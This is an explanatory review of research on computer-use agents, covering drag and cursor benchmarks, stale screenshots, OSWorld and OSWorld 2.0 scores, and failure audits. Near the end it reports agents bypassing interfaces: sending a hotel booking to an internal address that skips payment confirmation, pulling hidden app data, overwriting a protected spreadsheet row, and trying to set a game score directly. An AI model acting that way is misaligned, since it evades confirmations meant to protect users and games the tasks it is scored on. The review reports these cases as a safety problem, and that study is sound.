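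*DragOn* (Bout, Langevin and Riochet, 2026) tests models on four kinds of drag, with no chance to correct the result. The researchers work at H Company, which makes the Holo models. They took the correct positions from the software that drew each document, spreadsheet, slide or web page, which gave them 3.5 million training tasks on 286,000 screenshots and a private test set of 1,000 tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct drags. The last row is Qwen3.5-35B after training on the training tasks.

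| Model | All | Text | Cells | Sliders | Resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.7 | 7.6 | 37.2 | 57.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.7 | 9.2 | 28.0 | 45.6 | 20.0 |
| Holo3-35B | 23.2 | 20.8 | 34.4 | 14.4 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained | 35.3 | 33.2 | 13.2 | 62.8 | 32.0 |

Training helped least with spreadsheet cells, although the data included almost a million examples of them.

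Some of the scoring is stricter than real software. A slider drag has to end inside a 10-by-10-pixel box, which allows an error of about one percentage point on the slider above. Most sliders ignore vertical movement once the handle is held, so some drags scored as failures would have worked. Similarly, only the horizontal position matters when an agent widens a shape by its edge, but the benchmark accepts only a small box level with the handle. The training data follows the same convention, which gave the trained model an advantage. Claude Opus 4.7 also ran without extended reasoning.

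Many of the remaining resizing errors must be large, although Bout and colleagues conclude that most are small. With a much looser tolerance of 15% of the slide's size, the trained model's resizing score rose from 32.0% to 57.2%, which recovers only 37% of its misses. Opus 4.7 improved only to 16.0%.

The same researchers found that 50 of the 361 OSWorld tasks (13.9%) require a drag. Many of these tasks involve selecting cells or text, which an agent can often do with the keyboard. The share is 82.8% on AndroidWorld, mainly because opening an app usually starts with a swipe.

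### Selecting text

A text editor puts the cursor in the gap nearest to the pointer. If a letter is 8 pixels wide, the pointer can be off by about 4 pixels before the selection gains or loses a letter.

Liao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clicking*, built ScreenDrag, a set of 5,333 text selections in Word, PowerPoint and PDF readers. A drag succeeds if it starts and ends at the right words and both ends are within 3 pixels of the correct points. A small overshoot is allowed at the start or end of a line, where the software ignores it.

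The first column of numbers below shows how often each model produced a drag at all. The other two show the success rate among those drags, for isolated text and for text closely surrounded by other text.

| Model | Produced a drag, % | Isolated text, % | Dense text, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 85.7 | 21.4 | 8.1 |
| Claude's computer-use agent | 47.4 | 17.0 | 12.6 |
| Claude, told to drag | 96.9 | 16.9 | 11.4 |
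| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 84.6 | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Jedi-3B | 94.1 | 19.0 | 8.5 |
| GUI-Drag-3B | 100.0 | 43.6 | 22.9 |

Claude often clicked when it should have dragged. A hint in the prompt almost completely fixed this but didn't make the drags more accurate. The figures are for older versions of both companies' agents, not their current models.

GUI-Drag-3B is Jedi-3B trained further on 161,000 text selections. Existing interface data contained few suitable examples. Only about 0.7% of the screenshots in UGround had more than 25 pieces of text, so Liao and colleagues added about 20,000 pages from papers and similar documents. Text-recognition software located the words, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the instructions. The researchers also mixed in a tenth of Jedi's original training data, which largely preserved the model's clicking accuracy.

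An agent can often select text without a precise drag. Double-clicking anywhere in a word selects the whole word, so the click doesn't have to be exact. On three OSWorld tasks that involve selecting text, Claude and OpenAI's agent each completed two, often by clicking three or four times to select a sentence or paragraph. Liao and colleagues object that such shortcuts depend on the program. For example, a triple click selects a sentence in LibreOffice Writer but a paragraph in Word. An agent that checks the result can handle this difference, but it still needs another way to select part of a word.

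### Moving a visible cursor

People correct their aim by watching the pointer. In *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model called GUI-Cursor to do something similar. The program draws a cursor in the middle of the screenshot. The model describes where the cursor is relative to the target and gives a new position, and the program redraws the cursor there. This repeats until the model answers "STOP" or reaches a move limit, which was four during training.

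The training uses GRPO, with a reward based on the cursor's final position:

$$r=\begin{cases}1+\left(1-\dfrac{d_{\text{centre}}}{d_{\max}}\right)^2 & \text{inside the target}\\[2mm] 1-d_{\text{edge}} & \text{outside}\end{cases}$$

Here d_centre is the distance to the target's centre, d_max the distance from the centre to a corner, and d_edge the distance to the nearest edge, all measured relative to the image's size. On its own, this reward is barely higher for a hit than for a near miss. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, a valid click at (601, 85), near the corner of the Align Right button, gets a reward of 1.007, while a click at (626, 96), two pixels outside the button, gets 0.999.

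The model loses reward if it stops outside the target, leaves the target after reaching it, ends further from the target than its first guess, or returns to an earlier position. When Zhao and colleagues removed the penalty for stopping outside the target, the model soon learned to stop after a single move every time.

GUI-Cursor scored 56.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro when trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 58.1% when trained from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, compared with 50.1% for GTA1-7B. Much of that lead comes from cropping large screenshots around the first guess. Without this step, the Qwen version scored 45.3%, and a similar crop raised GTA1's score to 54.0%. After cropping, GUI-Cursor moved the cursor more than once on only 9.4% of the targets, so the visible cursor probably helped more during training than at run time.

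The benefit was larger on OSWorld-G's fine-grained manipulation tasks, where the UI-TARS version scored 67.4% and GTA1-7B 42.9%. Some of these tasks require the same precision as selecting text.

Models may need training to use a visible cursor. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2 fell from 88.8% to 36.3% when it had to correct its position over several moves. In a simpler test of whether a black cursor was inside a red box on a white background, it did well only near the centre of the image. An agent with this weakness could mistake a misplaced cursor for a correctly placed one.

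### Looking in the middle of a drag

Most agents send a drag as one command, so they don't see its effect until they have released the button. *Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separated moving, pressing and releasing, and gave the model a new screenshot after each. An agent setting a volume slider could then hold the handle, read the value, adjust it and let go.

One test used six short tasks, each with 150 examples. In the plain drag task, the model moves an object into the slot that matches its shape, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 succeeded every time. In a harder version, the pointer stays in the centre while the view moves, and the held object moves by an unknown multiple of the pointer command. For example, if a command of 100 pixels moves the object 40 pixels, moving it another 200 pixels takes a command of 500 pixels. In this version, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 2.0%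 of the time and Claude Opus 5 never did.

The models failed partly because they didn't experiment unprompted. On a sample of 50 examples, GPT-6 Astra's successes rose from 1 to 11 when it was told to explore first and that the view would move. A model with 9 billion parameters reached 92.0% after training on this kind of task. Ordinary desktop objects follow the pointer one for one, so these failures are less relevant to moving a file than to using 3D editors and other programs in which the view moves.

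Another task tests hovering. Ten identical items each show a different message, but only while the pointer is over them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 again scored 100%, but several specialised agents scored between 8% and 15%, about what random choice would give. The leading models should therefore be able to use hover menus, but smaller ones may not.

Lu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B to correct the position of a visible cursor before clicking. The model scored 58.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 56.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning, so the method helps ordinary clicks only slightly.

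### How often each type of action makes progress

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' actions step by step during long tasks. The NVIDIA benchmark has 305 tasks on Linux, such as building a workbook with a chart and then using it in a report and a presentation. The tasks average 9.2 subgoals each (2,814 in total), which the agent has to complete in order.

People first labelled each step of recorded runs, noting which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. This took more than 5,000 hours and produced 67,264 labels. The researchers then used the labels to test whether GPT-5.6 Sol could act as a judge. The model reads a whole run, including up to hundreds of screenshots, in one request. It agreed with people about whether a subgoal was completed in 94.1% of cases, close to the 95.6% agreement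 when a second person judged.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed every possible subgoal in 77.7% of the tasks, the highest score. The next table shows the share of steps that GPT-5.6 Sol judged to have made progress.

| Model | Clicks, % | Drags and moves, % | Keyboard, % | Scrolls, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0 | 73.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5 | 74.3 | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3 | 41.0 | 89.2 | 84.1 |
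| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9 | 66.5 | 73.7 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1 | 76.8 | 73.4 | – |
| Minimax M3 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 |

An accurate click on the wrong menu makes no progress, and checking finished work usually doesn't count as progress either. Typing requires no aim, yet GPT-5.6 Sol made progress less often with the keyboard than with clicks. Bad aim does explain some of Minimax M3's low score. Wang and colleagues found that it often clicked in the wrong place, for instance missing a window's close button.

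The figures for drags and moves need particular caution because they may rest on few drags. The category includes moving the pointer without pressing a button, which often has no lasting effect on the document. In the human-labelled runs, pointer moves made up 2.3% of actions, and the published breakdown lists no separate share for drags. The judge is also less reliable on progress than on completion. Its agreement with human labels on progress was 74.7 out of 100, compared with 94.1 for a second person.

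Even so, the rise from 41.0% for Opus 4.7 to 74.3% for Opus 4.8 is large enough to suggest a real improvement, and the researchers suspect specific training in pointer control. The number of finished tasks changed little. Opus 4.7 completed 76.7%, only about three tasks fewer than Opus 4.8, but it averaged 98.8 steps per task, compared with 67.1 for Opus 4.8. Agents can evidently make up for many unproductive steps by trying again or finding another way.

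### Recognising what changed

An agent has to notice that an action failed before it can recover. In *Desktop-Delta Bench*, Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) tested how well models interpret changes between screenshots. They recorded people doing office work on Linux and checked 2,013 examples by hand.

In 1,550 of the examples, the model sees the screen before an action and about a second later. It must identify the action as a click, drag, scroll, text entry or key command, and give details such as the position or the text. The table shows F1 scores for each type of action. These run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses an action of that type or reports one that didn't happen.

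| Model | Click | Drag | Scroll | Text entry | Key command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Always answering "click" | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The click scores are inflated because 71% of the actions were clicks. Drags are harder to recognise, perhaps because another action can have the same result. For example, a drag or a double-click can select a word. Pillai and colleagues also scored positions, but when the model mistook a drag for another action, they counted it as a failure whatever the margin of error. The low position scores for drags therefore partly reflect errors in identifying the action.

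In the other 463 examples, the model has to order three screenshots from a recording, often taken minutes apart. In 105 of these, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model isn't told when this happens. The best scores were 65.1% without an unrelated screenshot and 65.7% with one, compared with 8.3% for guessing.

Claude Opus 4.8 spotted the unrelated screenshot 97.1% of the time but gave a fully correct answer only 51.4% of the time. When it spotted the unrelated screenshot, it therefore put the other two in the correct chronological order in about 53% of cases, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

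A working agent has an easier task than the benchmark sets, because it has a record of what it just did and receives its screenshots in order. The benchmark measures an ability that agents need to check their actions, but not how often they fail to detect a failed click.

Some actions work without visibly changing the screen. For example, choosing a colour in a drawing program may have no visible effect until the agent draws. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) tells the model to assume success in such cases, while *EchoPath* (2026) tells its checking model to report an unchanged screen as blocked. The first rule can hide a missed click, and the second can lead an agent to repeat a click that worked, which might switch a setting back off. *VeriCUA* (2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by also reading files, databases and stored settings directly.

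### Outdated screenshots

A screen can also change while the model is choosing an action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) notes that a browser agent may need several seconds to choose, and the action then applies to whatever page is there.

Suppose an agent takes a screenshot of the letter in Writer and then takes four seconds to choose Align Right. After three seconds, an update notice opens over the toolbar, so the click lands on the notice's "Restart now" button. A test that scores clicks against the original screenshot would still count this one as correct.

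*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls such an action stale and defines it by comparing two screens:

$$v(a,o)>v(a,s)$$

The function v is 1 if action a is valid on a given screen and 0 if it isn't. The screen the model saw is o, and the screen that receives the action is s. In the example, v is 1 for o and 0 for s.

Just before it acts, a program can reduce this risk by comparing the current screen with the original capture. A blinking text cursor would raise false alarms if the program compared every pixel, but checking only the area around the target would miss a new window elsewhere that has taken the keyboard focus and would receive any typed text.

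If a page is still loading when the program takes the next screenshot, the agent may treat its click as failed and repeat it, perhaps submitting a form twice. The agent software in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) waits 0.8 seconds after each mouse or keyboard action and then returns a new screenshot. It also reports whether it delivered the action, but the model has to determine from the screenshot whether the action had the intended effect.

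A fixed wait is too short for a slow page and too long for a menu that opens immediately. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* proposes a separate component that monitors the stream of screen images and decides when the model should look. The component can also interrupt the model or cancel an action if the screen changes first.

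## From accurate clicks to finished tasks

If an agent hits its target 95% of the time and its misses are independent, it makes twenty clicks without a miss only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% accuracy, the figure is 82%.

A miss often does no lasting harm if the agent notices it. Suppose an agent with click accuracy p notices a share d of its misses and tries each of those clicks once more. Its chance of getting through n clicks is then

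$$P=\bigl[p+(1-p)\,d\,p\bigr]^n$$

If an agent clicks with 95% accuracy, notices nine in ten of its misses and retries those once, each click succeeds 99.3% of the time, and all twenty succeed 86% of the time. That is slightly better than 99% accuracy with no retries.

Real misses aren't independent. A model that doesn't recognise an icon will probably miss it again, and if it always misses the same 5% of targets, retrying doesn't help and the chance of getting through twenty clicks stays at 36%. Hard targets also cluster in particular tasks. An agent that never misses in half its tasks and hits 90% of targets in the other half still averages 95%, but it gets through twenty clicks 56% of the time.

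The calculation also leaves out the choice of what to click. If the agent has a 95% chance of choosing the right action at each step and a 95% chance of hitting the target, it completes twenty steps 13% of the time. Perfect clicking would raise this rate only to 36%.

### Changing the grounding model and keeping the planner

Researchers can measure how much grounding matters by changing the grounding model while keeping the same planner. Xie and colleagues did this on OSWorld, using GPT-4o as the planner and their Jedi models for grounding. The results for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results for the corrected version of OSWorld.

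| Planner | Grounding model | Test | Step limit | Tasks completed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | OSWorld | Not stated | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | Aguvis-72B | OSWorld | 15 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o | Jedi-3B | OSWorld | 15 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | Jedi-7B | OSWorld | 15 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o | Jedi-7B | OSWorld | 100 | 27.0 |
| o3 | None | OSWorld-Verified | 100 | 23.0 |
| o3 | Jedi-7B | OSWorld-Verified | 100 | 51.0 |
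| o3 | GTA1 | OSWorld-Verified | 100 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5 | GTA1 | OSWorld-Verified | 100 | 63.4 |

Both planners did far better with a grounding model. On its own, o3 failed 77% of tasks. With Jedi-7B it failed 49%, so better grounding removed about 36% of its failures. Poor localisation probably contributed to a larger share of them, because Jedi-7B still hit only 54.1% of the targets in OSWorld-G.

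The benefit of better grounding shrinks once the grounding model is reasonably good. Jedi-7B beat Jedi-3B by 3.2 points on OSWorld-G but by only 0.3 on OSWorld, which is within the variation between runs. Replacing Jedi-7B with GTA1 added about 2 points to o3's score, though the GTA1 agent could also run code. Keeping GTA1 and replacing o3 with GPT-5 added 10 points. By late 2025, a better planner raised scores more than a better grounding model did, at least for these pairs.

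More steps partly make up for poor grounding. With a limit of 15 steps, o3 alone completed 9.1% of the tasks and o3 with Jedi-7B completed 42.4%, a gap of 33 points. With a limit of 100 steps, the gap was 28 points.

Other systems change too many things at once to isolate the effect of grounding. Agent S2, a framework from the company Simular, completed 45.8% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50 steps, and its successor, Agent S2.5, completed 56.0% with o3 in 100 steps. These frameworks also organise the planner's work differently, so Agent S2.5's 33-point gain over o3 alone isn't all due to better clicking.

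### Native agents catch up

In mid-2025, the best pairs of planner and grounding models outperformed native agents. Yutori lists these results for OSWorld-Verified, all from agents without separate coding actions or an accessibility tree.

| Agent | Type | Result dated | Step limit | Tasks completed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with Jedi-7B | Planner and grounding model | July 2025 | 100 | 51.0 |
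| UI-TARS-72B | Specialised native agent | July 2025 | 100 | 27.1 |
| OpenAI's computer-use preview | Specialised native agent | July 2025 | 50 | 31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | General model | July 2025 | 50 | 43.9 |
| OpenCUA-72B | Specialised native agent | October 2025 | 100 | 45.0 |
| UI-TARS-2 | Specialised native agent | October 2025 | 100 | 53.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General model | October 2025 | 100 | 62.9 |
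| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Specialised native agent | March 2026 | 50 | 55.4 |
| Holo3-35B | Specialised native agent | April 2026 | 100 | 80.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | General model | August 2026 | 100 | 86.0 |

UI-TARS-2 completed almost twice as many tasks as UI-TARS-72B and slightly more than o3 with Jedi-7B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own practically tied with GPT-5 with GTA1. Since then, general models have taken the lead. They got better at planning and at locating things on a screen, so a separate grounding model added less.

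Size isn't decisive. Holo3 has 35 billion parameters and beat several much larger general models, including Kimi K2.6 at 73.1%.

### The record on OSWorld

When OSWorld appeared in 2024, the best model completed about 12% of its tasks, and people about 72%. Models have since passed the human figure. R&D World (2026) lists developer-reported OSWorld-Verified scores of 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. The highest official result in August was 90.2%, from Intelligence Indeed's agent framework, which can also run code.

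These scores don't show that the models are more reliable than people. The human figure comes from the original tasks, whereas OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of them. The tasks are also short, taking a person a median of about two minutes.

Small differences between the top scores mean little, because OSWorld has only about 360 tasks and most of the entries are single runs. Chance could shift a score of 86% by about 3.6 points either way. Some of the remaining failures also aren't the agents' fault. OSWorld has 134 scoring functions, according to its project page, which inspect the machine after the agent stops and can reject a valid solution. Dong and colleagues found that 10 of the 57 recorded OSWorld failures in their audit (17.5%) were wrong verdicts. One task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. As agents solve more of the sound tasks, faulty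 tasks will account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

### Longer tasks and two kinds of score

OSWorld 2.0, which the research group XLANG Lab released in June 2026, is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours (*OSWorld 2.0*, 2026). To file an expense claim, for example, the agent has to read a guide, collect receipts from an email account, match them to bank charges and find the employee's details in an old report. A new email may change the requirements while the agent works.

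A program checks the result against an average of 27 checkpoints, which gives each task a score sᵢ between 0 and 1. There are two ways to combine the scores of N tasks, which *RSIAgent* (2026) writes as

$$\text{Partial}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i,\qquad \text{Full}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[s_i=1]$$

An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would get a partial score of 96% and a full-completion score of 0%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts full completion, while OpenAI reports partial scores in its launch posts.

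At the June release, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of tasks with a partial score of 54.8%, so it earned about 43% of the credit on average for the tasks it didn't finish. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%.

Models with similar scores on short tasks can have very different scores on long ones. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on OSWorld-Verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1%. On the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, MiniMax M3 had a partial score of only 22.3%, compared with 41.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Unproductive clicks may be one reason, because only 39% of MiniMax M3's clicks in OSWorld-Pro made progress.

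The rate of full completion falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longest tasks.

Short tasks can also be hard. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard, based on thresholds for the agents' average partial score. Some of these tasks require the agent to close a moving pop-up or check an edited image visually. The percentages match one ninth and four ninths, so this group may contain very few tasks.

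Cost is another obstacle. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 for each task it fully completed. GPT-5.5 cost about $26 per attempt and $196 per completed task.

### Results since June

Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists newer scores, and Tabbit reproduces Anthropic's table for its Claude models. The table below adds two of the June results for comparison.

| Model | Tested by | Full, % | Partial, % | Conditions |
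|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | XLANG Lab | 13.0 | 49.5 | June version |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6 | 54.8 | June version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3 | 62.7 | Version not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4 | 68.3 | Version not stated |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0 | 66.9 | August version |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Not listed | 69.2 | Offline tasks, best of three runs |
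| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | Not listed | 70.5 | Offline tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not listed | 72.6 | Offline tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6 | 75.4 | Modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 36.1 | 72.9 | Modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7 | 77.9 | Modified tasks and grading |

The offline set contains the 82 tasks that work without internet access. Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for its Fable 5.1 report, and apparently evaluated the other two Claude models in its table with the same changes.

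Those changes seem to affect the score. Anthropic had earlier reported a partial score of 70.6% for Opus 5, about 5 points below the figure in the newer table. Subtracting 5 points from Fable 5.1's score would put it about level with GPT-6 Astra's, though on a different set of tasks. The results therefore don't show which of the two models is better at computer use.

Models have still clearly improved in tests under similar conditions. Opus 5 completed 31.4% of the tasks in runs by Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, while Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% when XLANG Lab tested it. Even Fable 5.1, with the modified grading, completed fewer than half of the tasks.

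Steel.dev has no result for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November. Google DeepMind reports scores of 81% to 87% on OSWorld-2.1, a later version of the test. These are probably also partial scores, since GPT-6 Astra's 80.9% is not far above its 72.6% here.

The step limit affects comparisons too. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's partial score rose from 20.3% with 150 steps to 49.1% with 500, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 46.7% to 49.5%. In these runs, Opus 4.7 could take only one action per step, whereas GPT-5.5 could take several. A low score at the 150-step limit may therefore mean that the agent ran out of steps.

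### How many failures are perceptual

Dong and colleagues' audit gives the most direct estimate. They excluded wrong verdicts and unclear cases, which left 122 genuine failures from five tests of web and desktop tasks. They then attributed each failure to the earliest mistake that made the run fail.

| Earliest decisive mistake | Runs | Share, % |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action without noticing that nothing changed | 36 | 29.5 |
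| Kept returning to a plan that didn't work | 20 | 16.4 |
| Broke a requirement of the task | 18 | 14.8 |
| Chose the wrong position or control | 9 | 7.4 |
| Stopped too early | 8 | 6.6 |
| Gave a tool the wrong arguments | 6 | 4.9 |
| Relied on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 | 4.1 |
| Skipped or botched a check | 4 | 3.3 |
| Lost information from an earlier step | 2 | 1.6 |
| Other or unclear | 14 | 11.5 |

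By this count, grounding caused 7.4% of the failures. Planning mistakes caused 35.2%, and failures to check or respond to the result caused 39.3%.

The grounding figure could be too low, because the largest category may include missed clicks. In one run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page stayed the same. An agent with a workable plan might repeat a click because it keeps missing or because the control does nothing. If every run in that category began with a missed click, grounding would account for 37% of the failures. The true share is probably much lower, since many of those actions must have hit a control that had no effect.

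The labels are also uncertain, because the two language models that assigned them agreed only moderately on the causes (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People reviewed all the disagreements. Most of the runs come from a collection published in 2025, so newer models may fail for different reasons.

On longer tasks, memory seems to matter more. XLANG Lab inspected runs from all the models it tested on OSWorld 2.0 and concluded that they mostly failed for reasons other than basic interface control. Agents forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. In one purchasing task, a new message overrode an earlier rule, but the agent kept following the earlier one. XLANG Lab doesn't report the share of failures due to each cause.

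Some of its other figures support the conclusion. XLANG Lab marked 45 of the 108 tasks as requiring visual or spatial precision, such as rebuilding a part from an engineering drawing. GPT-5.5's partial score was 51.2% on these tasks and 49.5% overall, so precision didn't make the tasks harder for it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.9% on them and 49.1% overall, which suggests precision was a modest handicap for it.

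Perception in a broader sense still causes failures. In a hotel-booking task, the agent acted on an outdated screenshot and clicked where a moving pop-up's close button had been. In the engineering task, agents produced a part that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry. A better grounding model wouldn't fix either problem. The first requires faster or continuous observation, and the second requires careful measurement and checking.

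OpenAI's latest scores also suggest that click accuracy is no longer the main limit for the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so misses fell by about two thirds. On the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the partial score rose from 65.7% to 72.6%, so lost credit fell by only a fifth. The two models differ in many other ways, but lost credit would probably have fallen further if missed clicks had been its main cause.

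The combined evidence suggests that wrong click positions cause roughly a tenth of failures for capable agents, with a wide margin of error. For o3, which was poor at locating targets, the estimate from the grounding experiment is a third or more.

Agents also do little to correct their mistakes. In *OSWorld 2.0*, recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of any model's activity. In the calculation at the start of this section, noticing mistakes made more difference than clicking more accurately, and the same applies to mistakes such as a wrong account code in an expense claim.

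### Using code instead of the interface

Agents can avoid many clicks by writing code. In XLANG Lab's analysis, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to web services. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 37% on this kind of work and 37% on the graphical interface. Across the models, terminal commands made up 24.7% of actions and mouse clicks 27.4%. These shares come from one run per task for each model.

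Code is often a better choice than clicking. A short script can rename a hundred files with no risk of selecting the wrong one. Some agents are therefore designed to use both. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent mouse and keyboard actions along with a separate role for running shell commands on the same machine.

On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on its own and 81.5% with Pointer Agent, a framework that lets it use code. Other features of the framework may also have contributed to the gain. When an agent can use code, its score is a weaker measure of how well it clicks.

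Code can also produce the wrong result. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. Claude Opus 4.7 used the spreadsheet program's graphical interface and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed one of the approvals. In another task, GPT-5.5 replaced an animated slide transition with a series of rendered images, which may look similar but isn't what the user asked for.

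XLANG Lab treats some of these shortcuts as a safety problem. In 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from an application in about 14%. A website's form may show a warning or ask for confirmation before it submits a payment, and an agent that sends the request directly can skip both.

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) gives several examples from the same benchmark. GPT-5.5 booked a hotel suite by finding the site's internal address for reservations and sending the booking there. In a game task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set its score to 150 directly. Steelman Labs writes that agents bypassed the interface in most tasks, but XLANG Lab puts the share at about a third.

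### Is computer use solved?

Furze, the education consultant, tried the models himself and calls the problem mostly solved. Such trials can show that an agent handles ordinary requests well, but not how often it fails. The scores above 85% on OSWorld-Verified also support his view, at least for short tasks in common software.

OpenAI makes a narrower claim, that GPT-6 Astra is the world's best computer-use model. It has an interest in the claim because it sells access to the model. Its evidence includes the ScreenSpot-Pro score and a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, against the 70.2% it lists for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI also estimates that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't give the share of tasks that Astra fully completed, which would be more useful to someone who wants to hand over a whole job.

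Steelman Labs argued in July 2026 that computer use is far from solved. The start-up is developing a separate model for fast control of interfaces, so it benefits if customers believe that existing agents can't do this well. It cites the 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and a best score of 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Both figures are now out of date. OpenAI lists 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, although this score and the 26.2% may be based on different tasks or scoring. Only about a third of the test's public tasks have graphical software as the main tool, so the test is also weak evidence about clicking.

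The start-up says models write code because they can't use interfaces as people do. This is plausible for moving targets and games that need quick reactions. It is less plausible for the newest models on ordinary screens, since GPT-6 Astra finds more than 90% of the small targets in ScreenSpot-Pro. Models may also write code because it is quicker.

XLANG Lab also concludes that agents are far from professional-level computer use. The benchmark's creators have some interest in showing that it is hard, but they published the tasks and the agents' runs, so others can check the results. Snorkel AI and Simular, which also helped create the benchmark, have since reported higher scores. Simular reported that its own commercial agent fully completed 28.3% of the tasks at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task.

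The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as solved. The best agents can operate ordinary software and finish most short tasks, but they make at least one error or omission in most long jobs. A partly finished job can still be useful if the user can quickly see what is missing. But an expense claim with a wrong account code may look complete, and neither the full nor the partial score measures how long a person would take to find the mistake.
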